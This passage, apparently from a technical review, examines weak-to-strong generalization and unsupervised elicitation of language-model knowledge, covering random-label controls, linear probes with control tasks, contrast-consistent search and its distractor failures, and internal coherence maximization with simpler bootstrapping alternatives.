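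Later tests on small open models give a similarly mixed picture. Krishna Kumar tried correct and swapped labels with models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Across eight datasets, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 69.5% zero-shot, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight wrong ones. Nearly half of the improvement from correct examples came from one dataset, in which the model had to decide whether two questions were duplicates:

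| Dataset | Zero-shot | Eight correct labels | Eight wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On duplicate questions, zero-shot prompting scored worse than random guessing, and adding examples with every label wrong raised the score by 31 points. A researcher who tested only zero-shot prompting and correctly labeled examples would credit the labels with a gain of 37.8 points, even though most of that gain didn't depend on the labels being correct. On film reviews, the wrong labels halved the model's accuracy. No single label-free prompt is reliably best on every dataset, so it makes sense to run both zero-shot and random-label prompts and choose between them on separate questions.

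Random labels can also lower accuracy if every example happens to get the same one. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the finding that random labels do little harm, using six base models with up to 8 billion parameters. But when all eight examples had the same label, accuracy on test items from the other class fell to 12% or less. The tasks were easy, such as telling descriptions of dogs from those of cats, and several of the models had scored 90–100% on them zero-shot. With five examples and two possible labels, independent random draws give every example the same label in one prompt out of 16 on average. Using equal numbers of each label, or as near as possible, avoids this.

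Weak labels may do more damage than random mistakes at the same error rate, because a weak supervisor's errors are likely to be plausible and repeated. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), wrong labels did the most harm when they came from classes similar to the right one. Deleting an example did 13.1 points less damage than mislabelling it, and using one rival class for all the wrong labels did 13.2 points more damage than spreading them across classes. These findings apply more directly to tasks with many classes than to Burns and colleagues' language tasks, which had only one wrong answer per question.

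### Does pretraining make prompting look too strong?

A strong prompting result may reflect how familiar the task is. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data of their models contained simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form, and other tasks may have appeared in online forums. If people have often written down the answer to a question, it is a likely continuation of the text, and a prompt may be enough to bring it out. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. (Test questions that appear in the training data themselves are a more direct form of contamination, which matters particularly for reinforcement learning.)

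Future models may be able to answer questions that no person can, so nobody will have written down the answers. A model might learn them through reinforcement learning or by combining what it already knows, and Burns and colleagues expect such latent knowledge to be harder to elicit. They conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting elicits likely text, while finetuning trains a model to report what it knows, whatever the source. If so, prompting controls on today's benchmarks underestimate how useful weak labels will be later.

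This objection limits what the control can predict, but it doesn't change what the control measured. If a prompted model already scored 74% on a benchmark, weak labels did not supply that 74%, wherever the knowledge came from. Leakage also makes the weak-to-strong results harder to extrapolate, since students finetuned on weak labels had the same pretraining. Researchers can't remove the influence of pretraining entirely. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that a student can surpass its supervisor when pretraining has already brought it close enough to the solution. The objection therefore depends on whether pretraining included the answers or only gave the model a useful way of representing the questions.

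Burns and colleagues reply with their image-recognition experiment, in which AlexNet was the weak supervisor. The students were two vision models, one with the older ResNet-50 design and the other a stronger ViT-B/8. Both were pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled pictures by making a network's outputs agree for different crops of the same picture, so neither had seen a class label. The researchers froze each model, trained a linear probe on its activations using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and tested the probe on another 10,000.

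| DINO model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student can surpass its supervisor without having seen the right answers in pretraining. This counters the strongest version of the objection, that weak-to-strong gains are only remembered answers.

Burns and colleagues' experiment, which trained probes on DINO models with AlexNet's labels, doesn't settle how much those labels contributed. DINO models can't take a written prompt, and the paper reports no other label-free control. Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. Measured from that baseline, training on AlexNet's labels took the stronger student 86% of the way to its ceiling. But the probe needed labels to learn which category was which, and a much smaller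 set of correct labels might have worked as well. If DINO already places pictures of the same kind of object close together, one or two correct labels per category could recover much of the gain.

Human guidance also shaped the students' pretraining. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, discusses how human supervision enters unsupervised models through their data and learning objectives. DINO learned from ImageNet photographs, which people had collected to illustrate the same 1,000 categories used in the test. People also recognise these categories easily, so the experiment shows that knowledge learned without labels can be elicited, but not that this works for knowledge beyond human ability.

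The experiment can't test the conjecture about prompting because it had no prompted model to compare with the finetuned one. A direct test would run prompting and weak-label finetuning on language tasks of similar difficulty, some common in the pretraining data and others absent from it. If prompting lost much more accuracy than finetuning on the unfamiliar tasks, the conjecture would be right, and a strong prompting score on a familiar benchmark would be weak evidence of how well prompting will work on tasks nobody has written about. Burns and colleagues left this test to future work.

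## What do linear probes show about knowledge already in the model?

A linear probe tests whether a model's internal activations already separate right answers from wrong ones, even if no prompt brings out the difference in the model's answers.

To fit a probe, a researcher gives a frozen language model a set of questions with proposed answers and records the activations of one layer at the last token of each text. Each text becomes a vector $h$, often of a few thousand numbers. Logistic regression then looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

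$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to 1 for texts labelled correct and close to 0 for texts labelled wrong. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model's own weights don't change, so the probe can only take a weighted sum of what the model has already computed.

A linear probe can score well for two reasons. The model may already compute whether the answer is correct, and the probe reads off the result. Or the activations may encode only simpler features, such as which words occur in the text, and the probe learns from its labels how to combine them into an answer. For example, a weighted sum of detectors for words like "dreadful" and "superb" would classify many film reviews correctly, even if the model did not represent any review's overall sentiment.

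Probes often score better than the same model's written answers, but this doesn't settle whether the model has knowledge that its answers leave out. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a talk on this gap, attributes it mostly to calibration. It attributes the difference in calibration to an uneven comparison, since the probe has had many labelled examples and the zero-shot prompt has had none.

### Control tasks and selectivity

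In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe a second time on arbitrary labels. They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags (noun, verb and so on). In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

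The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any tagging, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo had learned. Linear probes were the most selective kind that Hewitt and Liang tested for this task, although the linear probe still memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on meaningless tags.

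Hewitt and Liang also ran a control that changed the model instead of the labels. They kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the layers that combine words into sentences with untrained ones. A linear probe reached 96.3% part-of-speech accuracy on this version and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 points for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer. The probe on the trained layer was less able to identify individual words, so Hewitt and Liang infer that it relied on something the layer had learned about grammar.

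Other researchers accept the need for a baseline but dispute the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the task unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from a prompt scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but another test in the study suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the model's representations may help with the control task, so the score doesn't measure the probe alone.

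Control tasks need some adapting for weak supervision. Random tags work because the same words recur in the test set. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions, each question usually appears only once, so a probe that had memorised random labels would still score about 50% on new questions, and every probe would look selective. The control has to preserve something that recurs and might predict the answer, such as the topic.

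*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether an internal state copied from a model's chain of thought will recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The control probes therefore train on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. Position alone can't explain the ordinary probes' lead over these controls, which averages 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

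### What finetuning on weak labels does to the activations

OpenAI's weak-to-strong study used probes to examine what weak labels had changed inside the student. The researchers averaged test accuracy over a subset of their language tasks and fitted the probes to the model's final layer:

| Run | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gold-label probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a gold-label probe | 78% |
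| Finetuning on gold labels | 82% |

A linear probe trained on gold labels scored 10 points lower on the pretrained model than full finetuning did, so a weighted sum of the final activations doesn't capture everything the model can do on these tasks. After the model was finetuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe recovered 6 of those 10 points. Both probes were trained on gold labels, so the improvement came from a change in the activations, which made the right answers easier for a linear probe to extract even though many of the weak labels were wrong.

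The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of naive weak-to-strong finetuning. So in some cases, a student repeated its supervisor's mistake even though its activations still indicated the right answer. The researchers compare this with earlier work in which models trained on biased labels gave very biased outputs, but their activations separated the true classes surprisingly well.

The 6 points can't yet be credited to the weak labels, because nobody in the study finetuned the model on random labels and then fitted a gold-label probe. Finetuning might rearrange the final layer whatever the labels are. If this control run scored 77%, the finetuning procedure would account for 5 of the 6 points. If it scored 72%, the whole improvement would depend on the information in the weak labels.

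A probe on a middle layer of the pretrained model would also be useful. The final layer feeds directly into next-token prediction, so a model may compute an answer earlier and then discard whatever doesn't help with that prediction. Finetuning could raise the probe's score just by preserving the answer through to the final layer, in which case 72% would understate what the pretrained model had already computed.

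EleutherAI's replication did use a middle layer, but with weak labels. Llama 3 8B was the strong student, and the weak supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters. The team fitted two simple classifiers to activations from layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers. One was a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. The other gave each question the average weak label of the 50 training questions with the most similar activations. Both should depend more on whatever is most prominent in the activations than on the supervisor's quirks.

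The two classifiers did worse than plain weak-to-strong finetuning on many of the 21 datasets and occasionally did better. The team also tried cleaning the training data with them, either by dropping the 10% of examples where classifier and weak label disagreed most or by training the student on the classifier's predictions instead of the weak labels. Neither method consistently improved results, and changing the layer or the penalty didn't help much.

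EleutherAI suggests that ordinary finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the model "knows" about these tasks. The probes support this only weakly, because they were trained on the same faulty labels as the student and the team reports no gold-label probe for comparison. The linear probe may have failed because the weak labels led it to learn the wrong direction, or because no direction in layer 16 would have worked well.

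### Contrast-consistent search

A probe that needs no labels would come closer to a true control baseline. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$), and records the model's activations for both.
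2. The most obvious difference between the two groups is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" group from every member of that group, and does the same for the "No" group.
3. A linear probe assigns each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

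$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. For a pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputting 0.5 for both gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

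The trained probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ to sort the questions into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is "yes". For simplicity, Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both assignments on the test set and kept the better one. They also describe a way to choose between them without labels in principle.

They tested six models on ten datasets. The averages below leave out T0, a model that had already trained on nine of the ten.

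| Method | Labels used in fitting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt, calibrated | None | 67.2% |
| Top principal component of the contrast pairs | None | 70.1% |
| CCS | None | 71.2% |
| Linear probe | Gold | 83.7% |

On average, CCS beat the calibrated prompt by 4 points, about a quarter of the gap between the prompt and the gold-label probe. The difference varied widely by model. With T5, CCS scored 71.5% and the prompt 58.8%, while with RoBERTa the prompt scored 2 points higher.

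Two further results suggested that CCS was more than a classifier that happened to work. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when transferred to other datasets, so it hadn't just learned a peculiarity of one task. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the zero-shot accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns, Ye and colleagues note that the model behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the wrong answers, may have lowered the zero-shot accuracy.

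### Principal components

The principal-component method in the table appeared in the original paper, and later researchers gave it more attention. It takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each contrast pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions at zero along that direction. It has no consistency loss but reaches 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also found that the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of equal accuracy would. Most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs, which a person has to construct by specifying the question and its two possible answers.

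The two methods are more alike than they look, however. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction. Then

$$\text{Var}(a - b) = \text{Var}(a) + \text{Var}(b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(a, b)$$

This quantity is large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence, and when they have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Using the principal component as a control therefore removes this particular loss function but does not remove consistency.

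In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) separated the effects of CCS's consistency and confidence terms more directly, by removing one at a time. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS worked well. With only the consistency term, which motivated the method, average accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%. With only the confidence term, it stayed between 81% and 100%. Burns, Ye and colleagues had added the confidence term to rule out a useless solution, but it also favours directions in which the activations vary a lot.

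One of their results favours CCS. When they read the activations at the final full stop instead of at the answer word, CCS scored 92–98% on three datasets where the top principal component scored 51–56%. The useful direction on those datasets was the second or fourth component, and CCS still found it. Consistency seems to help when the right feature is present but isn't the most prominent one.

The accuracy of CCS can also depend on its random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 runs. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with an equation that ranks all the candidate directions. The top-ranked direction tracked whether the proposed answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

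### Random probes

Choosing the better of two labellings on the test set also raises the score expected by chance. A probe that is right on 30% of questions is scored as right on 70%, so no probe can score below 50%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) measured the effect by scoring randomly initialized CCS probes without training them. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%. Roger concluded that future work should compare CCS with random probes instead of a 50% guess.

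Roger then looked for other directions that worked as well by running CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Excluding the first direction lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and at least 20 such directions had similar accuracy. If the model represents its beliefs along one of them, the CCS loss is little use for identifying which one. The loss on new questions was sometimes higher than 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. A probe with such a high loss can still classify well, but its outputs are hard to interpret as the model's probabilities.

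In a reply beneath the post, one of the CCS authors agreed that the random-probe baseline was a good idea, but pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the error rate to a fifth. They doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, since UnifiedQA had been trained to answer questions and these datasets were among the easiest. They took the high random scores as further evidence that truth is a prominent feature.

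The author replied that the 20 directions may all sort the questions in the same way. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different planes can separate them. Roger had found that removing one direction, the line between the averages of the two clusters, reduced accuracy to about 50%, which the author took as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Other commenters thought this result had more to do with linear algebra than with language models. Comparing the probes' answers question by question would be a better test, because it would show whether the 20 probes make the same mistakes and are therefore effectively one probe.

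### Prominent features other than truth

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let $h(q)$ be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for those that don't, and take a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. The probe's final answer is then $h(q)$, whether $h$ stands for "the answer is yes" or "the question has an even number of letters".

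The proof shows that such a probe exists as a mathematical function, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and ran experiments to see which features CCS finds in practice.

They started with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and the other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment. The principal component now separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy.

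A probe that only detected "Banana" would fail the consistency test, because both halves of a contrast pair contain the word. To pass, the probe has to respond to a combination of words, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". A linear probe can do that only if the model's activations have a direction for the combination, as Chinchilla's apparently do.

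The next experiments used opinions, which are more realistic than random words added to a dataset. When each prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, while the principal component and a clustering method mostly predicted the correct topic.

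These experiments also have limits. The inserted features were much cleaner than most features in real data, and with an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her opinion.

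Defenders of CCS hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think this unlikely, since a model can better predict internet text by representing the beliefs of many people and groups. The transfer results don't settle the point, because a feature like "what most people would say" would also carry over from product reviews to science questions, and on ordinary benchmarks it would nearly always agree with the truth.

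CCS may also use more information about the answers than its name suggests, because all the original experiments had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced data can make CCS and similar methods fail. Someone without gold labels usually can't check the balance. Canavan and colleagues now include random probes as a standard baseline. In their 2026 stress tests, no method was reliable when another feature was more prominent than truth.

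In all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, however, a linear probe trained on gold labels still worked well. The activations still encoded the right answers, along with distractors such as the word "banana" and Alice's opinions. Training on gold labels singled out the right answers, which the unsupervised objectives did not favor over the distractors. Weak labels might do the same if they agree with the truth more often than with any other prominent feature. To measure how much weak labels contribute, researchers could fit CCS, a weak-label probe and a gold-label probe to the same activations. If the weak-label probe beats CCS and comes close to the gold-label probe, the weak labels have mainly helped to select a feature that the model already had.

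## Can label-free training match training on weak or correct labels?

Training a model on its own labels can match training on gold labels. This is one form of unsupervised elicitation, which draws answers out of a model using only unlabelled questions and the model's own predictions or activations. CCS, an early example, uses a probe. Newer methods use prompts and finetuning, which makes them easier to compare with a strong student.

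### Internal coherence maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, June 2025) introduced the best-known of these methods, internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and in which a pretrained model can easily predict each label from the others.

Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false. One claim says honesty is more harmless than lying, and another says the opposite. The other two make opposite claims about whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. A labelling that favours honesty but also cheating on the tests is hard to predict, because the labels for one pair suggest the wrong labels for the other. A labelling that favours honesty and correct code is easy to predict.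 One that favours lying and cheating is also easy to predict in a sense, but a pretrained model gives it a lower probability because it already associates the word "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* scores a set of labelled examples $D$ as

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ is its current label. Given all the other labelled examples in its prompt, the model assigns $y_i$ a probability, and the sum of the log-probabilities is the mutual predictability of the labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked correct. Without this term, the search could reach a high score by giving every question the same label. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

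The search adds labels one at a time:

1. The algorithm gives random labels to eight questions.
2. It picks another question, and the model predicts its label with the existing labels in the prompt. The algorithm favours questions that could contradict ones it has already labelled. It can also return to a labelled question, which gives it a chance to correct early mistakes.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries every consistent combination of the two and keeps the one with the highest $U$.
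4. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search.

The repair in step 3 is necessary because the penalty in the formula is weak. With $\alpha$ at 50, raising the probability of one label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 29 to $U$, while removing a contradiction adds only 1 or 2. Step 4 lets the search escape from a poor set of labels. At the starting temperature of 10, the algorithm accepts a drop of 5 in $U$ about 61% of the time. By the thousandth step, the temperature is about 1.3, and the algorithm accepts the same drop 2% of the time.

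The number of random starting labels also matters. The search often got stuck when every question started with a random label, while with no starting labels the model had to guess, because its prompt had no examples of the task. Eight was usually a good compromise. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, performance fell only moderately when all eight were wrong.

### Results against gold and human labels

The main experiments used three yes-or-no tasks with 2,048 to 2,560 training examples each. In GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B version for the other two. Both were pretrained models with no further training.

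| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot prompt) | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| None (CCS probe) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Individual human raters | – | – | 65.5% |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM closed about 96% of the gap between the zero-shot score and the gold-label score. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels. Those labels came from one rater per comparison, while the test labels were majority votes among four raters, so the human training labels were noisier than the test labels.

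A fourth task tested whether ICM could bring out an ability that people lack. Given two blog posts, the model had to say which one a man had written. Five human annotators were right on about 60% of the test pairs, and their 48 training labels were only 53.8% accurate. ICM, which used none of these labels, reached about 80%, the same as gold labels. Prompting the model with the human labels did much worse.

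The researchers also checked whether Llama simply tolerates label noise. They flipped some gold labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's labels. In many-example prompts, ICM's labels always did substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. ICM's mistakes probably fall on questions the model would have missed anyway, whereas random mistakes also contradict its answers on easy ones. Labels with the same accuracy can therefore have quite different effects, which complicates any comparison between self-generated labels and a weak supervisor's.

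The results were less one-sided with larger models and more human data. Wen and colleagues first reported that an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku without human labels beat its human-supervised counterpart. In the later version of the paper, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. A Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 unlabelled comparisons beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but the human-supervised model did better on average when it also had 5,000 examples. That human-supervised model reached 66% on two difficult test sets where most reward models were close to guessing.

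ICM also can't find a preference that the model has no reason to consider. In a task invented to test this, the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model was told only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. Even a weak supervisor who knew the rule could have helped.

### How much simpler methods recover

The 53–93% range given earlier for random-label prompts comes from a 2026 study by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, who used the same datasets and models with similar training settings. They broke ICM into its parts and used them to build methods that need less compute, but left out its direct search for mutual predictability.

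They started with a prompt of randomly labelled examples, to which they could add bootstrapping, the repeated self-labelling mentioned earlier. In the main version, they used zero-shot predictions as labels in prompts with eight examples, then used the predictions from those prompts as labels in longer prompts with 128 examples. For finetuning, the longer prompts had 32 examples.

The researchers also enforced consistency among solutions to the same GSM8K problem. They took the candidate solution that the model rated highest. If the model gave it a better than even chance of being correct, they marked it correct, along with any other solution that gave the same number, and marked the rest wrong. This method needs several candidate answers to the same question, which may not be available when a model is in use, so they applied it only to training questions.

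To finetune a model this way, they had it label 512 training questions, trained it on those labels, and then used the updated model to label the next 512. They repeated this until the model had gone through the training set three times.

| Method | Share of gap recovered by prompting | Share of gap recovered by finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random-label examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping plus consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

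The prompting gap is the difference between the zero-shot score and the score with many gold-labelled examples in the prompt. The finetuning gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and its score after finetuning on gold labels. The ranges show how results vary across datasets.

The model lacked different things on different datasets. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of few-shot prompting with gold labels, so most of the gain came from seeing the task's format. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points but levelled off at around 61%, while gold labels reached 68%. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap. Using only the model's most confident predictions in the next prompt helped on TruthfulQA after one round but added little after two.

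Finetuning a model on its own zero-shot predictions, with the contradictions removed, worked surprisingly well. It almost matched finetuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

These results don't settle which part of ICM matters most. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* credits mutual predictability and treats consistency mainly as a safeguard against useless solutions, although removing consistency ruined the results on Alpaca. In the online discussion of the paper, the mentor of the follow-up project became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another person who had tried to replicate the method also thought consistency mattered more, along with words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts. But bootstrapping chooses each label based on the others, so it may increase mutual predictability without measuring it. The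 follow-up shows that the compute-heavy search was unnecessary on these datasets, but not that mutual predictability was irrelevant.

### Problems with the original comparison

Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended with an extra space. Llama's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word that follows it, but not to a number, so a prompt that ends with a space makes a number more likely to come next. After "The capital of France is", the model continues with "Paris", but with a space added at the end, it may continue with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for zero-shot prompting and more for random-label prompting. The original comparison therefore probably made the controls look weaker than they were. The extra space may also have lowered ICM's scores, so its effect on the gap between ICM and the controls is unclear.

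The gender task shows how much the choice of control can matter. The original paper reported about 65% for zero-shot prompting and about 80% with gold labels, a gap of 15 points. The follow-up measured about 75% and 78%, a gap of only 3. The follow-up researchers could not fully explain the discrepancy, though prompt format may be part of it. If their zero-shot score is right, the model was already far better than the human annotators before ICM, and most of the apparent elicitation was due to a weak baseline. Random labels would have been a poor control on this task because they did significantly worse than zero-shot prompting.

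A more serious problem affects TruthfulQA. The paper describes its consistency rule as a requirement that two different answers can't both be true, but the follow-up reports that the rule actually used the gold labels. Any two answers to a question had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers London, Rome and Moscow have the same gold label, so a model that correctly labels one of them false must also label the others correctly. A method that uses this rule is not fully label-free. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their own figures for consistency on TruthfulQA may also be too high.

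They also couldn't reproduce ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65%, then fell to 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were right, and other groups reported similar trouble. Finding the peak requires gold labels, so stopping there would not be a fair fix.

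Even when it works, ICM is slow. Each new label requires the model to re-evaluate all the existing ones, so the compute needed grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

### Zero-to-strong generalization

Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024) had already bootstrapped successfully in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, starting with random labels and improving them over several rounds. They put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt and had the model label the training questions. They then used the model's most confident predictions, in equal numbers from each class, as the examples for the next round. For maths problems, the model wrote several solutions, and its confidence was the share that reached the same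 answer.

The results for Llama 3 8B after up to four rounds were:

| Task | Zero-shot | Random or invalid examples | Gold examples | Zero-to-strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classification tasks, 8 examples | 40.7 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 63.2 |
| 2 tasks with 28 and 77 classes, 16 examples | 21.4 | 2.5 | 29.1 | 33.4 |
| 2 sets of maths word problems | 53.5 | 38.9 | 62.2 | 64.2 |

The first two rows are macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and count every class equally. The last row is accuracy. On the maths problems, "invalid" examples had their reasoning steps in the wrong order.

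Zero-to-strong beat gold labels in all three rows. The gold examples were drawn at random, while zero-to-strong chose examples it was confident about, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this selection produced better examples. A gold-label prompt is therefore not a true ceiling, and a score above it doesn't mean that the model's own labels were better than correct ones. On the 17 classification tasks, the advantage almost disappeared with 16 examples, at 61.4 against 61.1. With Mistral 7B, zero-to-strong scored 49.0% on maths, below the 53.4% for gold examples.

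The method could recover from a very bad start. With 77 classes, a random label is right only about once in 77 times, and prompts with such labels scored far below zero-shot. On GSM8K, the method reached about 50% or more from nearly every kind of faulty example, but when the reasoning in the examples had nothing to do with the question, accuracy started at 3.9% and was 2.8% after four rounds. More rounds also stopped helping eventually. The model's confidence in its chosen examples kept rising for a while, but the accuracy of those examples fluctuated and sometimes fell.

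### Why coherent labels might be accurate

It can seem mysterious that a model improves by training on its own answers, since no new information about the task comes in. A theory from 2026 holds that the information comes from pretraining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a complete set of answers $\pi$ as

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(\pi(s_n) \mid \pi(s_1), \dots, \pi(s_{n-1})\big)$$

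where $\pi(s_n)$ is the answer to question $s_n$. Each term measures how well the model predicts an answer after seeing the earlier ones. ICM instead predicts each label from all the others, both earlier and later. The two measures are close relatives, but the theorems concern coherence and don't directly cover ICM.

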